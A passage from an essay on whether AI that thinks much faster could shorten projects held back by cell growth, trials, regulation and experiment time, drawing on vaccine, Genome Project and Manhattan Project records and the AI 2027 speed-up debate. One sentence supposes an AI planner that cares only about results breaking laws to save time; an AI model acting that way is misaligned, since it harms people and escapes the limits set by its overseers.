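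Computers must spend a minimum amount of energy for each bit of information they erase, and Amodei lists this among the laws that limit the density of computing. The law applies only to erasing, and a computer can calculate with very little erasing. In comments on a copy of Amodei's essay on LessWrong, an online forum, one reader estimated that a common AI chip used about ten million times the minimum energy. Another explained that a computer can avoid most of this energy use by saving the result of a calculation and then running the calculation backwards, which clears its working memory without erasing anything. This roughly doubles the running time and needs enough memory to hold the intermediate results.

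### The pace of living things

Pregnancy is the standard example of a step that nobody can hurry, since it takes about nine months however many people help. A couple who want to have a baby cannot avoid those months by changing plans, because pregnancy is part of the goal. A couple who want to raise a child could adopt instead, which may be quicker or slower.

New equipment may change where a baby develops without changing how long it takes. Many babies born at 24 weeks survive in intensive care, and in 2017 researchers in Philadelphia kept lamb foetuses alive for up to four weeks in bags of fluid. If such a device ever replaced the womb completely, pregnancy would no longer be an unavoidable step in having a baby, but the baby would presumably still need about nine months to grow.

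Some organisms can grow faster than they usually do. Plant breeders who keep the lamps on for about 22 hours a day can raise up to six generations of spring wheat a year, compared with two or three in an ordinary greenhouse. Human cells in a dish typically divide about once a day, while some bacteria divide every 20 minutes, so a team that can study its enzyme in bacteria could grow enough bacteria overnight.

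The enzyme team can't use this plan if it wants to know how the enzyme behaves inside a human cell. But if it only wants to know whether it works, the team may be able to test the enzyme in bacteria or cell extract without spending the 25 days. So the biologist's choice of question can matter as much as how fast cells divide.

### Facts that don't exist yet

A team can't count the patients alive five years after a treatment until those five years have passed, a wait as unavoidable as one set by a physical law. But if the team only needs to know whether the treatment works, it may finish sooner.

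How much sooner depends on the drug. Amodei argues that much of the slowness of clinical trials comes from the need to measure drugs that barely work. A standard formula shows how large the effect is. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a drug lowers the death rate, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, researchers who divide patients equally between the drug and a placebo need to observe roughly

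31.4 / (ln r)² deaths

where r is the death rate on the drug divided by the rate without it, and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that 1,000 patients join on the same day and that a fifth of untreated patients die each year.

| Effect of the drug | Deaths needed | Time until they have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the death rate by a fifth | about 630 | about 5 years |
| Cuts the death rate by half | about 65 | about 5 months |

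A planner could shorten a drug trial from five years to five months by designing a better drug, without changing the patients or the rules. The shorter trial would miss slow side effects, and a planner can't count on finding a drug that good. Still, today's trials take as long as they do partly because of the drugs they test.

### Consent and stocks

Some steps are slow because someone else has to agree. A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration, so every lawful plan must include that step. The agency aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug within ten months of accepting it, and on a priority application within six. Those periods are policies that the agency could change. It could also refuse the application, and then waiting wouldn't help. Unlike delays caused by growth or the speed of light, the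 wait for consent can be close to zero or unlimited, depending on a decision that the planner doesn't control.

A company willing to treat patients in any country has more options, because approval from any one of several countries' regulators would be enough. It still needs approval from one of them. Selling the medicine illegally would serve a different goal, and Amodei says that an aligned AI, meaning one that shares its makers' values, would not want to break the law or harm people to save time. A planner that cares only about the result would have more actions to choose from.

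Ordinary people's consent matters too. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss Narayanan's idea that the outside world holds back AI development. Developers of driverless cars learn from failures on real roads, so they must wait for failures to happen, and people may be reluctant to act as test subjects while the faults remain. In *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), a reply to Amodei's essay, the economist Tyler Cowen says he considers human imperfections and existing institutions and laws more binding than Amodei does. He therefore expects slower progress, but doesn't estimate how much slower.

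Stocks take time to build up because what people make today helps to make more tomorrow. Suppose a project needs a million robots, there are 1,000 now, and robots can build robots. The wait is

doubling time × log₂(robots needed / robots at the start)

which comes to about ten doublings, or ten years if the stock doubles every year. Thinking can change all three quantities. A simpler robot that doubles its numbers in six months cuts the wait to five years. A plan that needs only 100,000 robots removes more than three doublings, and so does finding 9,000 suitable machines already at work somewhere else. Some time remains for any plan that needs more machines than exist, because making a robot's parts takes time.

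Knowledge can be a stock as well. In his newsletter, Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith gives the example of Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors for the most advanced chipmaking machines. If one of these mirrors were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre high. According to Smith, nobody can write down how Zeiss does it, because the method consists of many small techniques spread among its employees. He makes a similar claim about Chinese refiners of rare-earth metals, who have accumulated such techniques over four decades.

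Smith thinks AI may shorten this kind of wait. A refinery could record everything its workers and machines do, and an AI could suggest small changes, see which ones work and suggest more. He asks readers to imagine companies improving their processes five times faster than today, but he has no measurement to support that figure. Competitors probably don't have to repeat the four decades, but each suggestion would still need a trial in a working plant.

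### Amodei's five factors

Amodei's essay has the best-known list of things that would hold back very capable AI. He imagines millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works ten to 100 times faster than a person. He asks what would still limit such a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and names five factors:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals, hardware and people respond at their own pace, and experiments often have to follow one another because each builds on the last.
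- **The need for data.** Like Kelly, Amodei gives the example of particle physics, where greater intelligence might help mainly by speeding up the construction of a bigger accelerator.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Chaotic systems stay hard to predict, even for a very powerful AI.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and governments are hard to change. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts.
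- **Physical laws.** Beyond the limits on light and computing, he gives the example that stirred pudding does not unstir.

He then gives examples of how intelligence could work around these factors in the long run. An AI might develop a way to learn from cells in a dish what researchers can now learn only from live animals. It might build the instruments that collect the missing data, or help to create jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. He adds that the factors would never fully disappear and that physical laws are absolute.

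In automated planning terms, the AI gains new actions and loses landmarks, which are steps that every plan must include. Each of these changes takes time, and Amodei treats their speed and order as the main question.

His forecast for biology is 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. He is "very skeptical" of 100 years of progress in one year, yet open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten. He seems to expect a minimum delay that applies however much progress the AI makes, rather than a limit on the speed-up, since both scenarios are at least 100 times the ordinary pace. Experiments and new hardware take a certain amount of time, and researchers have to repeat them a certain number of times to learn what they can't deduce. The AI could run many projects in parallel, but none would finish in less than the minimum time.

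If each round of experiments takes two weeks and a project needs 20 rounds, the project will take at least 40 weeks. A planner can lower that minimum by shortening the rounds or by learning more from each. Amodei says AI may choose its experiments better, so the number he calls irreducible is his guess about what would remain after that improvement. He supports his optimism with the history of CRISPR, a gene-editing tool developed from a bacterial immune system. By his account, biologists had known of the system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

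The history of CRISPR is good evidence that a long delay need not contain a step that takes equally long. It is weaker evidence that thinking alone would have removed the delay, because biologists worked out the system's function in 2005 by matching pieces of its DNA to viral DNA in public databases, which had held very few such sequences in the 1980s.

### The burden of proof

One commenter on LessWrong objected that Amodei's factors are less solid than he makes them sound. The commenter did not see how anybody could be "confident that there are 0 ways to speed them up or circumvent them" for most of the factors, given that AI systems would do many times more intellectual work than humanity has so far done on any topic. Another commenter accepted that experiments depend on one another but expected better machines to speed them up. This commenter thought humanlike robots alone would make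 experiments at least ten times faster than working through people.

The objection is correct about confidence. The claim that a project cannot take less than a year covers every possible plan, and apart from physical law and goals that contain a date, nothing in the previous examples supports a claim that broad. But doubting that a wait is unavoidable does not provide a way to avoid it. Someone who says the project will take a week needs a week-long plan, or at least a reason to think the planner will find one. The robots are a step towards such a plan, though the commenter offered no measurement for the tenfold figure, and moving a dish more quickly does not make the cells in it divide any faster.

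Past failure to find a way around a step is some evidence that none exists, and the evidence is stronger the harder people looked. Suppose a fast substitute initially seems 50% likely to exist. If earlier researchers would have had an 80% chance of finding any substitute that existed, their failure lowers that probability to 17%. If they would have had only a 5% chance, because they had little time to think or no reason to look, it falls only to 49%. Drug companies have had strong reasons to shorten trials, whereas a laboratory that can tolerate a 25-day wait may never have looked for anything quicker.

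The commenter's objection also applies to bottlenecks one at a time, but a project has to get past all of them. Suppose a project has 20 slow steps, and each has a 90% chance of having a fast substitute. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 20 have one is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. So a person can reasonably doubt each claim that a particular step is unavoidable and still be 88% confident that at least one of those claims is true.

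Independence is a strong assumption, because one new tool might replace many steps at once, as a good simulation of a cell would replace many different experiments. The robots or tiny machines that the second commenter expects to speed up every experiment would also be tools of this kind. If the 20 substitutes were always available together or not at all, the chance of having all of them would be 90%.

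Even an 88% chance that some slow step remains is a poor guide to the minimum time, which depends on how long the remaining steps take. Suppose the 20 steps happen one after another, each takes five days, and a substitute takes almost no time. Waiting then falls from 100 days to ten on average, with a 96% chance that it is at most 20. The planner would most likely still face an unavoidable step but would finish several times sooner.

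Now suppose one step takes 81 days and the other 19 take a day each. The total is again 100 days and the average remainder is again ten. But in nine cases out of ten the long step has a substitute and about two days of waiting remain, while in the tenth the planner has to wait at least 81 days. The 19 short steps hardly matter for a project like this one, so the argument should be about the evidence on whether the long step has a substitute.

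If a planner could not avoid two days of waiting, it could still finish a job that used to consist of 100 days of waiting up to 50 times faster. Those two days would matter to someone who needed the answer within an hour. They would also matter in a long series of projects that each depend on the result of the last, since 50 such projects would still take 100 days.

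## What human projects show about shortening plans

People have long shortened slow projects without fast-thinking planners. They pay to speed up steps on the critical path, overlap steps they used to do in sequence, or change the method. Project records show how much time these approaches have saved and how often they have failed.

### Paying for a shorter project

Kelley and Walker built prices into the critical-path method. Each job has a normal duration at a normal cost, and a shorter "crash" duration at a higher cost. The difference gives a price for each day saved. Suppose the enzyme team faces these invented prices:

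| Step | Normal length | Shortest length | Price of each day saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Design the gene | 20 days | 15 days | $2,000 |
| B. Make and ship the DNA | 15 days | 3 days | $400 |
| C. Grow the cells | 25 days | 25 days | no price buys a day |
| D. Write the software | 30 days | 15 days | $700 |
| E. Analyse the recordings | 40 days | 30 days | $1,500 |

The team first shortens the step that costs the least per day saved, so it pays the DNA supplier to deliver faster. Once this has saved ten days, the chain through the software is critical too, and to finish any sooner the team has to shorten both B and D, or a step that lies on both chains.

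| Project length | What the team shortens | Price of each day saved | Extra cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 90 days | B | $400 | $4,000 |
| 90 to 88 days | B and D together | $1,100 | $6,200 |
| 88 to 78 days | E | $1,500 | $21,200 |
| 78 to 73 days | A | $2,000 | $31,200 |

If each day of the project costs $1,200 in rent and wages, the team should stop shortening the schedule at 88 days. The shortest possible schedule is 73 days. A manager who rushed every step would spend $40,300 and still finish on day 73, because 13 of the days saved on the software would become float instead of shortening the project.

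A fast thinker finishes A, D and E in almost no time, so B is the only step left worth paying to shorten. The project then takes 28 days, and the maximum speed-up rises from 2.5 to about 3.6. Neither money nor fast thinking shortens C.

### A vaccine in 342 days

A well-documented recent case of a shortened project is the COVID-19 vaccine that Moderna developed with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The vaccine uses messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions to cells, to make them produce a protein from the surface of the virus. The immune system then learns to recognise the protein.

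Chinese authorities shared the genetic sequence of the virus on 11 January 2020. According to Moderna's *63 days from sequence selection to Phase 1 study dosing* (2020), the company and its NIH partners settled the vaccine's design two days later, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. The final-stage trial, with about 30,000 volunteers, began on 27 July, according to NIH's *Phase 3 clinical trial of investigational vaccine for COVID-19 begins* (2020). The US FDA authorised the vaccine for emergency use on 18 December.

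Moderna's vaccine took 342 days from sequence to authorisation. If the design had taken no time, the total would have been 340 days, a speed-up of 1.006 times. The last 25 days went mostly on preparing and reviewing the application, which is largely reading and judging. If they had taken no time either, 315 days would have remained, a speed-up of about 1.09 times. Under the plan Moderna used, faster thinking could therefore have saved little time, as Amdahl's law predicts.

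The design took two days partly because researchers had done most of the thinking before the outbreak. NIH scientists had already worked out how to hold the protein in a stable shape. Moderna had already brought nine other vaccines against infectious diseases to trials, in which more than 1,400 people had taken part. A team starting from nothing would have had far more thinking to do, so faster thinking would have saved it more time.

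A typical vaccine takes about ten years or longer to develop, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Federal Efforts Accelerate Vaccine and Therapeutic Development* (2020). Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took about a tenth of that, so changing the plan saved years, while designing the vaccine instantly would have saved two days. This comparison slightly overstates the time saved, because the ten years include early research that was already done when Moderna started, and they end in a full licence rather than emergency authorisation.

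### Where the other 340 days went

Moderna's slides *Developing COVID-19 Vaccines in Record Time* (May 2020) date the application for the second-stage trial to 27 April. For the final trial, the table uses dates for the median volunteer, who had the second dose around 23 September, since half the volunteers were at least nine weeks past that dose by 25 November.

| Dates in 2020 | Days | What happened | What fixed the length |
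|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 January | 2 | Researchers settled the design | Thinking |
| 13 January – 7 February | 25 | Moderna made the first batch | Manufacturing |
| 7–24 February | 17 | Moderna tested and shipped the batch | Laboratory tests |
| 24 February – 16 March | 21 | NIH prepared to give the first dose | Preparation and permission |
| 16 March – 27 April | 42 | First volunteers had two doses and two weeks to respond | The body |
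| 27 April – 27 July | 91 | Second-stage trial, review of data, preparation of the final trial | A mixture |
| 27 July – 23 September | 58 | Middle volunteer joined and had two doses | Recruitment (30 days), then the body (28) |
| 23 September – 23 November | 61 | Two months of follow-up, while infections accumulated | A safety rule |
| 23 November – 18 December | 25 | Application, review and authorisation | Institutions |

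Overlap shortened the schedule most at the 91-day interval in the middle of the table. The first trial was due to follow its volunteers for 12 months after their second dose, so a company that waited for it to end could not have started the final trial before April 2021. Few companies would wait that long, and GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) notes that some overlap is normal even in ordinary times. GAO's auditors examined six vaccines backed by the US government and found that every company that reached a final trial had started it before finishing its first.

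The companies also ran animal studies alongside the human trials or relied on studies of earlier vaccines of the same type. One chose a dose likely to work without looking for the smallest effective dose, accepting that people might get more than they needed. Another said it would normally take six months to review second-stage data before starting the final trial, but in 2020 the review took three weeks.

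Some steps still had to wait for others. Moderna (2020) said that before the final trial could begin, it needed immune and safety results from the first trial after the second dose, a safety report from the second trial, and animal studies showing that the vaccine protected against the virus and did not make the disease worse. A planner that thought a million times faster would still have had to wait for people's immune systems to respond to two injections given four weeks apart.

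The final trial had to wait for infections and follow-up data at the same time. Researchers can see whether a vaccine works only when unvaccinated people fall ill. FDA (2020) also asked for a median of two months' follow-up after the second dose. The agency reasoned that harmful effects of a vaccine generally begin within six weeks, and that two months was the shortest period that could give some confidence that protection would last.

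The wait for infections turned out not to limit the trial's speed. The design called for 151 cases, with interim analyses before then. By 7 November there were 95 cases, five in the vaccine group and 90 in the placebo group, which was enough to show an efficacy of 94.5%. Two weeks later there were 196. If infections had come at half the pace, the trial would still have had about 98 cases by 21 November, when the two months of follow-up were just ending.

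That margin came from a very effective vaccine and a surge in infections that autumn. *Progress and Pitfalls in the Quest for Effective SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) Vaccines* records that a few months earlier, researchers had feared that countries would suppress the virus and leave the trials with too few cases to compare. NIH's researchers prepared by forecasting where infections would rise so that they could recruit near those places first, using thinking to shorten a wait for events outside their control.

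The waits that came from the body or the safety rule add up to 42 + 28 + 61 = 131 days. If everything else had taken no time, the vaccine would have arrived 2.6 times sooner. Any greater speed-up would have required different trials or different rules.

### The plan that nobody used

A well-known alternative at the time was the challenge trial, in which researchers give volunteers a vaccine or a placebo and then deliberately infect them. *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith, 2020) proposed in March 2020 to replace the final-stage trial with a challenge trial of about 100 healthy volunteers aged 20 to 45, followed by a safety study of at least 3,000 people.

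Berry, Berry and colleagues (2020), in *A cost/benefit analysis of clinical trial designs for COVID-19 vaccine candidates*, simulated a challenge trial and three kinds of ordinary trial, assuming a vaccine that was 50% effective. To prepare for a challenge trial, researchers have to choose a strain of the virus, manufacture it and find a dose that infects people without making them too ill. The challenge trial took 221 days from start to licence if these preparations took 30 days, and 311 if they took 120. The best of the ordinary trials, which stopped as soon as the results were clear, took 246 to 306 days.

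The real trial took 144 days, less than any of these. Berry and colleagues had allowed 120 days for the application and its review, but the real process took about 25. They had also assumed that the vaccine would be much less effective than it was. Their estimate was reasonable in the summer of 2020, but it shows that a careful forecast can badly misjudge which steps will shrink.

Their other assumptions give a rough idea of how much time a challenge trial would have saved. Suppose the preparations were complete by 27 July. Volunteers would join in a day, have two doses 28 days apart, wait another 28 days for immunity and spend 14 days under observation. The result would have come on about 6 October, a month before the real trial's first analysis. But the safety study would still have needed two months of follow-up. If it recruited 5,000 people at 250 a day, half of them would have reached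 two months by around 3 November, about 20 days earlier than in the real trial. Cutting the follow-up to one month as well would have saved about 48 days in all.

Several scientists and ethicists were considering challenge trials in February and March 2020, according to *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*, so a lack of ideas did not prevent this plan from being used. The objections were that doctors had no reliable treatment for a volunteer who became seriously ill, and that young people's reactions reveal little about older people's. The ordinary trial could estimate protection in people over 65, at 86.4%, though with a wide margin of error. Researchers in London infected the first volunteers in March 2021, three months after the vaccine was authorised, to study the infection itself rather than test a vaccine. A faster thinker would have thought of challenge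 trials sooner but would still have had to persuade the regulators.

If the goal is to vaccinate a population, the critical path extends past authorisation. Companies started large-scale manufacturing during the trials, with the government bearing the financial risk, and Moderna signed a deal with the manufacturer Lonza on 1 May, almost three months before its final trial began. Even so, by the end of January 2021 the two companies with authorised vaccines had released only 63.7 million of the 200 million doses due by the end of March. One factory waited four to 12 weeks for materials that used to ship within a week. As in the enzyme project, after the planners shortened one chain of steps, another became the longest.

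### The Human Genome Project

Yudkowsky and Soares offer a different example on the If Anyone Builds It website, the Human Genome Project. This international effort to read the three billion letters of human DNA began in 1990 and was planned to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished about two years early and $300 million under budget, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to people who kept noticing bottlenecks and working on them.

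The change of method was real. For most of the 1990s, laboratories separated DNA fragments in slabs of gel that technicians prepared and loaded by hand. Around 1999 they moved to automated machines that used thin glass tubes. Competition from a private company, Celera, also pushed the public project to publish a rough draft first and correct it later. In early 1999 the project had sequenced less than a fifth of the genome, and by June 2000 it had a draft of about 90%. (The website puts most of the work in the final two years, which is too late. The project spent its last three years mainly on filling gaps and correcting errors.)

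The Human Genome Project saved little time against its original schedule, though. It took twelve and a half years, from October 1990 to April 2003, instead of the planned fifteen, a speed-up of 1.2. The planners had expected better machines from the start and had set aside the early years for mapping the genome and developing technology, so the plan already included part of the late acceleration. The 2003 sequence also lacked about 8% of the genome, mostly long repetitive stretches that the machines of the time could not piece together. Researchers filled these in by 2022, after engineers had built machines that read much longer fragments.

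### Several routes to one bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is the usual example of spending money to save time. A bomb needed either uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium, or plutonium, which has to be made in a reactor. In 1942 nobody knew which method would yield enough of either, so the managers backed several at once. They eventually built three kinds of uranium enrichment plant and the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State. Together these cost about $1.4 billion of the project's $1.9 billion.

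Pursuing several methods at once helped in a way that nobody had planned. None of the three uranium enrichment methods was good enough alone in time, but engineers found that they could run the uranium through the plants in turn, each starting with the previous plant's output. In 1944 physicists at Los Alamos discovered that plutonium from a reactor would not work in the simple gun design they had been developing. They switched most of the laboratory to implosion, a harder design that a small group had been studying since 1943. Without that group's work, they would have had much further to go. The first bomb test, in July 1945, used plutonium.

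It is hard to say how much time the parallel routes saved, because nobody ran the project one route at a time. The Soviet programme gives a partial comparison. Its scientists knew that a bomb was possible, and spies had given them a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, which spared them much of the thinking. Their first test still came four years after the crash programme began in August 1945, longer than the Americans had needed to get from their first working reactor to a test. The historian David Holloway argues that the supply of uranium did the most to set the pace. This is about as close as history comes to a test of what happens when a project is handed much of its design, and the slow steps still largely determined how long it took.

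### Late software

Fred Brooks managed the development of a large operating system at IBM in the 1960s, and in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) he stated what people now call Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." New people have to learn the project, and whoever teaches them stops working on it during that time. A larger team also has more pairs of people who may need to talk, ten in a team of five and 45 in a team of ten.

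Suppose a team of five has four weeks of work left and the manager adds five people. For three weeks the newcomers produce nothing and take up half of the original team's time. The original five therefore complete only a week and a half of the planned work, and all ten then need another week and a quarter to finish the rest. The project takes 4.25 weeks, slightly longer than it would have without the new people. With ten weeks of work left, the same decision would shorten the project to 7.25 weeks. Whether Brooks's law holds therefore depends on how late the help arrives, and Brooks himself called the law an outrageous oversimplification. In Tarek Abdel-Hamid's 1989 simulations of software projects, adding people always raised the cost but did not always delay the finish.

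The law applies less to a mind that thinks faster than to one that has more helpers. If newcomers needed only one day to learn the project, the team in the example would finish in just over two weeks instead of four. For this reason, Trammell thinks copies of an AI may be easier to add than people. But in the 2026 experiments, some teams of agents were slower than a single agent.

### Forecasts and overruns

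When somebody chooses a new plan, its advantage is still a forecast. People are often too optimistic in such forecasts, a tendency Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted about 34 days on average, or about 49 if everything went as badly as it possibly could. They took 55 days on average, and only about 30% finished within the time they had predicted.

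The students knew that they had missed deadlines before. When the researchers recorded people's thoughts as they made a forecast, most described how the work would go and few mentioned how earlier work had gone. In another experiment, people who had to connect their past record with the current task made forecasts that were about right on average. More thinking about the plan would probably not have helped the students, because their mistake was to think about the plan instead of their record.

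Large projects also often exceed their estimates. In 2002, Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues examined 258 transport projects and found that nearly nine in ten cost more than estimated. The average overrun was 28%, and for railways it was 45%. Estimates had not improved in 70 years. In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner draw on more than 16,000 projects of many kinds. Only 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits.

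An overrun measures how far a project exceeded its estimate. A railway that took twice as long as its builders estimated may still have followed the fastest plan available, if their estimate was too low. Flyvbjerg argues that many builders underestimated deliberately, because a low estimate helps a project win approval. His figures are therefore strong evidence for doubting a planner's estimate of how long a new plan will take, but weak evidence about how much time a better planner could have saved.

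In *How Big Things Get Done*, Flyvbjerg and Gardner find that projects go wrong when people rush through planning and then discover problems on site, where every delay costs far more. They recommend planning slowly and building quickly. This favours a fast planner, because a mind that could do two years of planning in a day would get the benefit without the delay. The kind of project also matters a great deal. Cost overruns averaged about 1% for solar power and 120% for nuclear power. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical panels, so builders learn from the first hundred, while a nuclear station is close to a single enormous object that nobody can test until it is nearly complete.

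### How far the comparison carries

This record probably understates what a fast planner could do. People compare few plans because comparing them takes months, and a large workforce does not make up for this. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, including a few thousand scientists and engineers. Over three years, the scientists and engineers probably did about as much thinking as one mind running a thousand times faster than a person. But they worked in parallel, and when one question depended on the answer to another, settling it still took days or weeks.

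The successes are also a selected sample. People write books about the Manhattan Project because it worked. The vaccine programme shows this selection on a small scale, because GAO followed all six candidates. All six had support from the same government and overlapped many of the same steps, but by the end of January 2021 only two had authorisation and one had not yet entered a final trial. Moderna's 342 days was one of the two best results out of six, so a planner who had to choose one candidate in advance should have expected to wait longer.

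More importantly, those plans mostly removed slack. If a six-month review can shrink to three weeks, then for most of the six months nobody was working on the data because people had other things to do. Removing that slack took money (the US government had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020), officials ready to answer quickly and a shared sense of urgency. It required few discoveries, because drug companies knew long before 2020 that they could overlap trials and build factories early. They had seldom thought it worth the financial risk.

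The vaccine makers gained years from a plan that any of them could have written down in 2019, so their example counts against the claim that faster thinking would save time by finding a different plan. It doesn't show how much time a fast thinker could save by removing slack from ordinary projects, which have no emergency behind them. Those projects probably contain a great deal of slack, but a planner without money or authority could remove very little of it, even after finding it all.

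Since 2020, people trying to develop vaccines faster have had to deal with the steps that contained no slack. In 2021 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which had paid for Moderna's first batch, set a target of 100 days from identifying a new virus to having a vaccine ready for authorisation. In 2020, waiting for the human body to respond and for the safety rule to be met took 131 days, which is already longer than the target. Much of the coalition's plan is therefore to work before the virus appears, by designing and testing prototype vaccines for each family of viruses that might cause the next pandemic.

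## AI research as a test case

Past human projects, such as the development of vaccines in 2020, can only hint at how much time a planner that thinks a thousand times faster than a person would save, because none of them had one. AI companies now give a growing share of their own research to AI systems, so their work is the closest thing to a direct test of whether a faster thinker finds a faster plan or just waits for the slow steps of the old one.

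The thinking in AI research consists of choosing experiments, writing the code for them and interpreting the results, and AI systems do more of it each year. The slow step is usually running the experiment. To test an idea for a better training method, a researcher has to train a model with it, and thinking faster doesn't make the chips run faster. More chips would allow more experiments at once, but data centres take years to build, so a company's computing power is more or less fixed over a short period. The output of AI research is also easier to measure than that of most sciences, for example by how much computing a developer needs to train a model to a given standard. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that better methods cut the computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019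 and 2026.

AI research should be an easy case for replanning because its experiments run on computers, most of them need no approval, and a planner can often shrink or divide them. If a fast thinker can't find a plan that avoids the slow steps here, it probably can't in medicine either, but success here would be much weaker evidence about medicine.

### The argument over AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI speeds up AI research until machines outdo people at every cognitive task. The software engineer Steve Newman replied the same month in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law*.

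The forecasters first estimated how long people would take to get from each milestone to the next with no help from AI and no additional chips. They then estimated how much the AI available at each milestone would speed up the work. The last column below applies Amdahl's law to their speed-ups.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Time people alone would need from the previous milestone | Speed-up of AI research | Share of the work that can stay at its old speed |
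|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Any coding task at an AI company, much faster and more cheaply than the best engineer | – | 5 | under 20% |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The job of the best human AI researcher, faster and in many copies | 3.4 years | 25 | under 4% |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best person | 19 years | 250 | under 0.4% |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best person | 95 years | 2,000 | under 0.05% |

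The last three stages would take people about 117 years. If each stage kept its starting speed-up (5, 25 and 250 times, respectively), they would take 22 months, or less if the speed-ups rose during the stages. The forecast of a fast transition therefore depends almost entirely on the speed-ups. Lifland himself gave only a 20% chance that events would move as fast as the scenario describes.

Newman thought that speed-ups this large left no room for anything to go wrong. For a researcher who works 2,000 hours a year, 4% of the time is 80 hours, 0.4% is eight hours and 0.05% is one hour. Even these allowances assume that everything else takes no time. If the rest of the work went 50 times faster, a 25-fold speed-up would leave time for only about 41 hours of work at the old speed.

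He also thought AI research includes much work besides experiments. People collect and clean data, design tests of a model's abilities, manage training runs, check for safety problems and bring in experts to judge answers in law or business. Suppose there are 200 such activities, each at least 0.1% of the total work. If AI did not help with ten of them, at least 1% of the work would stay at its old speed, and the research as a whole could not go more than 100 times faster.

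The forecasters expected this kind of objection. They imagined an AI that is far better than people at choosing which experiments to run but doesn't run them any faster. Although running experiments takes half of researchers' time, research could still go more than twice as fast. Suppose a team needs ten experiments to find one improvement, and each takes a week of thinking and a week of running. If the thinking took no time, the work would take ten weeks instead of 20, a speed-up of 2. If the AI also chose so well that two experiments were enough, the work would take two weeks, a speed-up of 10.

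That is replanning, because the AI leaves out eight of the slow steps. Newman accepted that choosing good experiments could make up for some delays but doubted that it could make up for all, since research includes many activities that no choice of experiment removes. He also expected the ability to choose good experiments to arrive well after the ability to run them.

### What a milestone includes

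Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered that the forecasters had defined their milestones by the AI's weakest relevant skill. A superhuman AI researcher does the whole job of the best human researcher, so it must be at least competitive at any activity that would otherwise hold up the work. He applied this to Newman's ten stubborn activities. If the AI is only as good as a person at them but works 30 times faster, that 1% of the work takes a thirtieth as long, and the ceiling on the overall speedup rises from 100 to 3,000.

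Under this definition, Amdahl's law no longer limits the speed-up, but the milestone is harder to reach. The AI has to match people at nearly everything, not just write code and run experiments, and its builders can't use its help while they are building it. The forecasters estimated that getting there from a superhuman coder would take 3.4 years, but said this was partly a guess that the methods that worked for coding would also work for research.

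Newman withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would hold back progress after each milestone, but thought he might raise his estimate of the time needed to reach the milestones. He now thought one of the main open questions was how fast progress would be on messy tasks without an easily checked result. Lifland expected a smaller gap between messy and tidy tasks, because a coding job that takes a person months is also vague and hard to check along the way. Newman still found the largest speed-ups hard to believe, but he wrote that his intuition might be wrong and that he had no strong evidence.

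Newman also left open whether such speed-ups are possible with a roughly fixed supply of chips, data and human experts. Greenblatt had challenged Newman about the chips. He would expect mathematics to advance more than 1,000 times faster if somebody made a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians and ran them all at 1,000 times human speed. He argued that Newman's general points about complex work apply about as well to mathematics, so computing power must be what makes AI research different.

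One reply to Newman estimated that better choice and flawless execution could make experiments on the same computing power more than 100 times as useful. On this reasoning, the best employee of an AI company probably gets ten times as much out of the chips as the median employee. An AI that was ahead of the best employee by twice that gap would get 10 × 10 = 100 times as much as the best employee. This requires that today's best researchers get no more than 1% of what their chips could yield. That is possible, but the tenfold gap is a guess, and the argument extends it beyond the range of human ability. Some questions, such as finding a threshold dose, also need a minimum number of tests.

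### A company whose researchers think slowly

Newman's critics asked him to consider a hypothetical AI company with as many chips as OpenAI but only 300 researchers, who think and write code 100 times more slowly. None of them is better than the median machine-learning researcher in the United States. This company would presumably make much slower progress. If so, a company with faster, better and more numerous researchers should make much faster progress.

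In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland work through a version with three companies that each use the same total amount of computing.

| Company | Time to work | Staff | Quality of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 1 week | 800 | Nobody above today's median |
| NormalCorp | 1 year | 4,000 | Like a future leading AI company |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 | Everyone world-class |

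AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best human and 50 times faster, so they do 50 years of work in one. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. He infers that AutomatedCorp should be at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and his best guess is about 20 times.

The inference requires that speeding researchers up helps about as much as slowing them down hurts. Under Amdahl's law, it helps less. Suppose thinking and experiments each take half the time. The table shows the effect of making researchers 100 times slower or faster for different elasticities of substitution, which measure how readily thinking can replace experiments.

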